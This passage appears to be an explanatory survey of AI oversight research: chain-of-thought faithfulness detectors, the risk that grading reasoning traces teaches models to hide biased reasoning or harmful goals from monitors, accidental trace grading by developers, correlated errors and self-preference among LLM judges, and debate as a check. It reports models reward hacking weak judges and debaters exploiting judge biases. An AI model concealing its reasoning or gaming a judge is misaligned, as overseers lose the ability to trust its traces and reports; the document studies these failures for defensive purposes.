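A probe's labels come from hint tests, so it learns the errors in those labels and may fail on kinds of influence that the tests didn't include. It also detects only a correlation, and the network may represent the user's hopes without using them. Only an experiment that alters the activity could show whether they affected the answer.

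*Verbalising Model's Computation for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness Detection* (2026) presents a detector that tries to explain its verdicts, which a probe does not do. It translates the model's internal activity into words and tracks how strongly the ideas needed for the answer appear in each layer of the network as the trace progresses. It identified unfaithful traces better than earlier methods on two benchmarks. The paper still recommends treating the results as a diagnostic aid, not as a true account of what the model did.

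### What happens when developers grade traces

If traces are useful evidence, developers may be tempted to reward models for writing good ones. Suppose a grader gives a lower score to any trace that mentions the user's hopes. Training reinforces whatever avoids the penalty, so the model might learn to ignore the user's hopes, or only to stop mentioning them. In the second case, the forecasts would still be as biased, but the trace would no longer show it. Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) warned in *Chain of Thought Monitorability* that the usefulness of traces may be fragile for reasons like this, and asked developers to consider how their decisions affect it.

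OpenAI's policy is not to put strong pressure on traces, but it discovered that it had accidentally graded some. During the training of several recent models, the language models that scored their attempts also had access to the traces. For GPT-5.4 Thinking, the affected grader scored 1.5% of attempts. Anthropic made a similar mistake with Claude Mythos, Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6, exposing about 8% of traces. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* points out that this error went unnoticed for a long time.

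OpenAI investigated and concluded that the accident had probably done little harm. Seeing the traces had no measurable effect on the graders' scores, and the models' monitorability stayed about the same during the affected training. OpenAI also graded traces on purpose in a series of experiments, nearly all of which involved more graded samples than the accident had. The experiments did not substantially change the trace features that the researchers measured.

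OpenAI showed a draft of its findings to Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, which published *A review of "Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL"*. The reviewer mostly agreed, and judged that the evidence removed about 80% of the extra concern that the accident would otherwise have caused. The reviewer was still concerned about rare but important admissions. Suppose a model mentioned a harmful goal in one in 1,000 of the affected traces, or about 15 in every million attempts, and the grader lowered its score each time. The model might learn to leave such goals out of its traces without changing the average monitorability score, which mostly reflects other things.

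The reviewer put the probability of this at roughly 3%, but the published evidence couldn't rule it out. Two graders with slightly different instructions sometimes disagree, so an effect on 1% of scores couldn't be distinguished from that disagreement. The deliberate experiments also measured other features of the traces, and rare admissions might disappear before those features change.

Avoiding direct grading of the trace may not be enough. According to the review, rewards for the final answer can also change how a model writes its trace, and new models often learn from text produced by older ones, picking up any bad habits in it.

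Developers could instead reward models whose traces pass the tests described above, but scores could then rise while the traces became worse records of the reasoning, or the reasoning itself got worse. In experiments from *CRoS* (2026), models rewarded for changing their answers when someone cut the trace wrote shorter traces with less useful information. Their answers then depended more on guesswork, so a cut at any point changed them more often. Models rewarded for being misled by inserted mistakes explored less and corrected themselves less.

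Bakker and Anwar (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, report better results when the reward instead depends on how much the trace helps predict the model's own output. They tested this on three models whose traces had become less informative, for example because training had compressed them, and monitorability improved in all three. This training also helped monitors predict unsafe responses from models whose traces had not deteriorated. But a trace can predict an output without explaining it. If the assistant's trace stated the 70% at the start and gave no reasons, a reader could predict the answer perfectly without knowing whether the figure came from the trials or from the user's hopes.

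## Whether the checker shares the model's mistakes

Even if a trace records exactly how the drug assistant reached 70%, the checker must be able to spot the assistant's mistakes. If the checking model overlooks the same difference between two trials that the assistant overlooked, it will accept the argument. A checker adds information only to the extent that its mistakes differ from the assistant's.

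Suppose two judges each get 20% of yes-or-no questions wrong. The probability that both are wrong about the same question is

both wrong = p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁) × p₂(1 − p₂))

where p₁ and p₂ are the error rates and ρ is the correlation between the errors. If the errors are independent, ρ is 0 and both judges are wrong in 4% of cases. If ρ is 0.5, both are wrong in 12%.

The independent judges agree on 68% of questions, and the correlated judges agree on 84%. Accepting only unanimous verdicts would cut the error rate from 20% to 6% with the independent judges, but only to 14% with the correlated ones. Someone could easily mistake the correlated judges' higher rate of agreement for a sign of reliability.

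### How often models make the same mistakes

*Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (Gorbett, Shaham and Jana, 2026) tested 15 open models on the same true and false statements, without letting them reason in writing first. After the researchers adjusted for the models' tendency to answer "yes", two models both accepted the same false statement 13% of the time on average. Probes that read the models' internal activity reduced this to 9%, but only because the probes were more accurate. Their errors were at least as correlated as those in the written answers.

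Evaluators often try to avoid shared errors by choosing a judge from a different developer. In this study, pairing models from different families lowered the error correlation for one type of probe from 0.36 to 0.26, but shared errors fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. For another type of probe, shared errors rose slightly.

The formula shows why the benefit is so small. If two judges are each wrong 20% of the time, lowering the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26 reduces shared errors from 9.8% to 8.2%. Keeping the correlation at 0.36 and lowering both error rates to 15% reduces shared errors to 6.8%. A more accurate judge from the same family can therefore be a better choice than a less accurate one from another family. Individual pairs varied from 0.5% to 29%, so measuring a particular pair is safer than relying on who made the models.

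Models that write text can also share errors with models that don't. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared LLM judges with Jev, the commercial model that returns only probabilities, and found that the LLM judges repeated nearly all of Jev's confident errors. Some of these may not be real errors, because if the human raters followed an unwritten convention, every model would appear to make the same mistake.

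Researchers often express the value of a panel as its effective number of votes, meaning how many independent judges would be equally informative:

effective votes = n ÷ (1 + (n − 1) × average correlation)

With an average correlation of 0.39, nine judges are worth 2.2 votes, and no panel of any size can be worth more than 2.6.

How many votes a panel of LLM judges is worth depends on the measure. Li (2026), in *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?*, found that 32 judges were worth about two votes when measured by right and wrong answers, but between 4 and 6.5 people when measured by how varied their errors were. In *SynthAVE* (2026), a panel of 21 combinations of models and prompts was worth about 2.6 votes but still outperformed each of its members.

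*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) found less benefit. Nine models from seven families judged how pairs of sentences were related, such as whether one followed from the other. All nine agreed on 319 of 1,000 items and were wrong on 9.1% of those. If their errors had been independent, the figure would have been roughly 0.02%. The best single judge did about as well as the panel or better, but identifying that judge required knowing the right answers. Asking the models to reason in writing before answering made their errors more correlated.

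Kohli counted an answer as wrong if it differed from the majority of 100 people, so some of the shared errors may come from ambiguous sentences. But on items where at least 80% of the people agreed, the panel was still worth only 2.7 votes.

Models also resemble one another when they review papers. Kim, Yoon and colleagues (2026), in *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers*, had 45 scientists assess reviews of 82 papers from *Nature* and its sister journals. Two AI reviewers raised the same point 21% of the time, compared with 3% for two human reviewers. These figures include valid points, so they measure similarity rather than shared error. About a quarter of the AI reviewers' points were ones no human had raised. A journal with several human reviewers may therefore gain a good deal from adding one AI reviewer, but much less from adding a second.

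### Judges that favour their own answers

The risk of shared mistakes is greatest when a model grades its own work. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026) asked eight models 620 questions that doctors had submitted while treating patients. Each model then ranked all eight answers without seeing which model had written each one. To separate favouritism from quality, they compared the rank each model gave its own answer with the average rank the other seven gave that answer.

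Every model favoured itself, by an average of 1.22 places out of a possible seven. GPT-5.6 Sol favoured itself most, by 2.94 places, and Qwen3.8-27B least, by 0.32. Removing the grading criteria made little difference. Telling the models who had written each answer reduced the bias slightly, to 1.15 places on the questions tested both ways, so hiding names does little to prevent it.

These figures are less useful for comparing judges. The other judges already ranked Claude Opus 5's answers second on average, so its bias of only 0.97 could hardly have been larger.

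*Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) found that a judge model favoured its own answers more when it recognised them as its own. Style may explain part of this. But a model that believes a treatment works will also recommend it when answering and approve of that recommendation when judging. Whether the recommendation is a mistake depends on the treatment. Ansari and colleagues had not finished collecting doctors' verdicts, so their results show that a model and its outside judges disagree about its answers, but not which is right.

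### Whether people do better

People may make more varied errors than models do. Kohli estimates that ten people were worth between 4.0 and 5.8 independent votes on the sentence tasks, about twice as many as the nine models. This estimate probably favours people, because the same people's majority vote defined the right answers. Independent judgements are also of limited use if each person is often wrong.

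*DeepFact* (Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2026) tested how often specialists are wrong when they check the claims in AI research reports. The researchers recruited PhD students who had published in their fields, which included public health and control theory. Each student wrote research questions, received reports answering them, and chose the three they felt most confident checking. The students could consult the literature, and received full pay only if they passed a hidden test.

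For the test, a quarter of the claims each specialist checked were known-answer items, whose status the researchers had already established. The researchers made false items by altering real sentences from the reports to introduce the kinds of errors they had seen research agents make, such as citing the wrong source, reversing cause and effect or dropping a qualification. For true items, they chose narrow claims with a citation, then had a model and a person confirm that the source supported them. When the researchers later revealed the items, the specialists agreed with 99.3% of the intended answers.

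The specialists working alone judged only 60.8% of the 143 hidden items correctly. Because 120 of the items were false, someone who rejected them all would have scored 84%. In at least 33 of their 56 mistakes, the specialists accepted a false claim.

Huang and colleagues then used a procedure called Audit-then-Score. A model checks the same claims, and wherever it disagrees with the current label, it must submit its own verdict with evidence. An auditor, in this case the original specialist, compares the model's case with the case for the current label and keeps whichever verdict is better supported. The researchers score the model only after making these corrections, so it doesn't lose points for being right when the specialist was wrong.

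After three rounds of audits, each with a stronger checking agent, the specialists' accuracy reached 90.9%. The results of the first audit suggest why the procedure worked:

| Before the audit | Items | Specialist right after the audit |
|---|---|---|
| Both right | 64 | 64 |
| Specialist wrong, model right | 40 | 32 |
| Specialist right, model wrong | 23 | 19 |
| Both wrong | 16 | 0 |

The specialists and the model were both wrong on 16 items. About 15 would be expected if their errors were independent, so the errors were almost unrelated. The specialists were good at deciding which side was right when they disagreed. But they corrected none of the shared errors, and when a model and the existing label make the same mistake, there is no dispute to audit. In later rounds, stronger models raised some of the disputes that earlier ones had missed.

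No comparison group rechecked the claims without a model's help, so part of the improvement may have come from looking at the same claims again. The specialists spent about half as much time on the three audits combined as on their first attempt, so the procedure adds fairly little work once the initial labels exist.

Audits can also overstate a model's accuracy if they cover only disagreements. Huang and colleagues compared their checking agent's verdicts with the labels in SciFact, an older set of scientific claims, and reviewed the cases where the two differed. The agent's estimated accuracy rose from 84.6% to 94.7%. The estimate could not have fallen, because nobody reviewed the cases where the agent and the label agreed, including any where both were wrong.

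### Planted errors and natural ones

Known-answer items measure how well a checker finds the errors that the test's designers thought to plant. Natural errors may be harder to find, especially those the designers would also miss.

*Does a Governed Confidence Score Know When a Text-to-SQL Answer Is Right?* (2026) tested whether a system that turns questions into database queries would withhold wrong answers from users. The researchers planted some errors in correct answers, and the model had produced others naturally. The system withheld 70% to 90% of the planted errors that only an LLM judge could detect, but only 43.7% of the natural errors. It also withheld between a third and two fifths of the correct answers used for comparison, so it was only slightly more likely to withhold a natural error than a correct answer.

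*Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026) plants mistakes in scientific papers and acknowledges that its mix of errors may differ from the mix in real papers. Huang and colleagues reduced this problem by copying the kinds of errors research agents make, but they could copy only errors they had noticed. A checker that finds the planted errors may therefore still miss natural ones, though missing planted errors clearly shows a problem.

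### Correcting for a judge's errors

If evaluators know how often a judge makes each kind of mistake, they can correct its totals. They need its sensitivity, the share of bad claims that it flags, and its specificity, the share of good claims that it leaves alone. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) recommends a formula that epidemiologists use for imperfect medical tests:

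true share of bad claims = (share flagged + specificity − 1) ÷ (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Suppose a judge with a sensitivity of 0.8 and a specificity of 0.9 flags 20% of the claims in a set of reports. The estimated share of bad claims is 0.1 ÷ 0.7, or 14%. In a set of 1,000 claims, about 143 are bad. The judge flags 114 of these and 86 of the 857 good ones, for a total of 200.

The correction applies only to the total. It doesn't identify which 86 of the 200 flagged claims are good, so it is little help in judging a particular claim.

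It also becomes unstable when the judge is weak. In the example, each additional percentage point of flagged claims raises the estimate by 1.4 points. If sensitivity and specificity were both 0.55, each additional point would raise the estimate by 10 points, so a small error in any of the inputs could make the result meaningless.

The formula is also accurate only if the judge's error rates in the test apply to the claims it is now checking. Suppose the 0.8 was measured on planted errors, but the judge catches only 40% of natural ones. The true share of bad claims would then be 33%, more than twice the estimate.

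A judge's error rates can also depend on which model it is grading. In *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, Fiedler (2026) had Mistral Large grade two models' answers to biology questions. Sensitivity plus specificity minus 1, which is 0 for a judge that guesses and 1 for a perfect judge, was 0.38 for answers from Qwen 2.5 and 0.09 for answers from Gemma 3. In one of Fiedler's comparisons, applying one model's error rates to both led to a confident conclusion that the better model was worse. Fiedler recommends measuring the judge's error rates separately for each model, which requires more human labels. If the people who provide those labels are right as rarely as Huang and colleagues' unaided specialists, their mistakes will carry over into the correction.

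### What each check takes on trust

Evaluators can also rely less on judges. Each method below replaces some of the judges' verdicts, but people still have to take part of the check on trust.

| Method | What it uses in place of a verdict | What people still take on trust |
|---|---|---|
| Proof checkers such as Lean | Fixed rules for each step | That the formal statement and its axioms express the intended claim |
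| Logs | A record made by the software that runs the agent | Someone's view of which searches and documents mattered |
| Planted errors | Answers fixed in advance | That natural errors are about as easy to find |
| Controlled evidence, as in EDB-Bio | A withheld result, or a belief calculated by Bayes' rule | That the model handles real evidence in the same way |
| Consistency relations, as in the arbitrage profit | The logic that connects several questions | That someone described the connections correctly, and that the answers aren't consistently wrong |
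| Later results | What happened | That success on settled questions carries over to unsettled ones |
| Debate | An opponent's attempt to expose mistakes | That the judge can recognise the better argument |

A checker can miss faults even when it has a complete log. *Can LLM Judges Catch Unsafe Clinical Actions?* (2026) gave LLM judges full records of an AI agent's clinical work with planted faults. The judges were good at detecting wrong doses, units and patient identifiers, but much worse at detecting clinical values the agent had misreported. Some judges appeared to recognise a fault but didn't consider it a reason to flag the record.

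Consistency relations can reveal some shared errors without an answer key. Gorbett and colleagues asked pairs of models about statements such as "Sixty-one is larger than seventy-two" and "Sixty-one is smaller than seventy-two". If both models accept both statements, a checker can tell without doing the arithmetic that they share an error. If both accept only the false one, their answers are consistent and the arbitrage profit is zero. On three of the datasets, contradictions revealed between 30% and 78% of the false statements that both models accepted in their written answers, after adjustment for the tendency to say "yes". The check could not distinguish the remaining shared errors from agreement on true statements.

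### Debate before a weaker judge

Debate is meant for cases where the judge knows less than the models it assesses. Two models argue for different answers, or one proposes an answer and the other criticises it, and a person or weaker model decides. Supporters hope that recognising a flaw someone else points out is easier than finding it unaided.

*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, October 2026) reports experiments with 507 people. People chose between two statements about an unfamiliar scientific or technological subject, read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and chose again. Their accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. Accuracy didn't improve when people instead questioned a single model that argued for one side.

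The starting point was below 50% because the researchers had arranged for about half the judges to begin with a false belief about the subject. Debate helped to correct these beliefs, but the judges still did only slightly better than chance.

When AI judges weren't assigned a starting belief, GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 84.9% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, although the fall could be due to chance. Larger panels of AI judges didn't significantly improve accuracy. When identical judges discussed a debate, those in the minority gave up a right answer more often than they corrected a wrong one.

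Debaters can also win by exploiting judges' cognitive biases. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (2026), most human judges sided with the debater who did this. Only 2 of the 8 judges who decided based on inconsistencies in the arguments sided with that debater, compared with 119 of the 188 others. Eight people are too few to establish that looking for inconsistencies protects a judge, but the result is a reason to test whether training judges to look for them would help.

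The strongest evidence for debate comes from training. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a Gemini model on mathematics problems, using the verdicts of a weaker model, the judge, as the reward. Without a critic, the model learned to write wrong solutions that the judge accepted, so its reward kept rising while its accuracy fell. When the same model also learned to criticise its solutions, the judge stayed accurate for much longer. The model's accuracy peaked at 74.7%, compared with 72.6% without a critic and 77.3% when the researchers rewarded right answers directly.

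This worked only after Kenton and colleagues limited the length of the criticism. In early trials without a limit, the critic won almost every time by writing more, because the judge favoured long arguments. The 150-word limit stopped this, but it also kept the critic from fully explaining complicated mistakes.

In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) tested when a critic is useful, using five pairs of stronger debaters and weaker judges on programming and logic problems. Debate helped in three pairs, mainly because the judges accepted fewer wrong answers. In these pairs, the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and the judge checked the critic's claims. In the other two, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge checked less itself once a critic had spoken. A single criticism worked about as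 well as a longer exchange, so the method needs less computation. Five pairs are too few to establish a general rule, but before relying on a debate, a developer could measure whether the critic is better than the judge and whether the judge checks the critic's claims.

Debate doesn't eliminate shared mistakes, because in all three of the experiments with AI debaters described here, the same model argued both sides. When a critic is free to agree, as in Elasky and colleagues' tests, it may endorse an error that it shares with the model it is criticising. The judge will then hear two arguments for the same wrong answer. If the critic were assigned to argue against the answer, the judge would always hear an objection, but the critic might still attack the wrong step.
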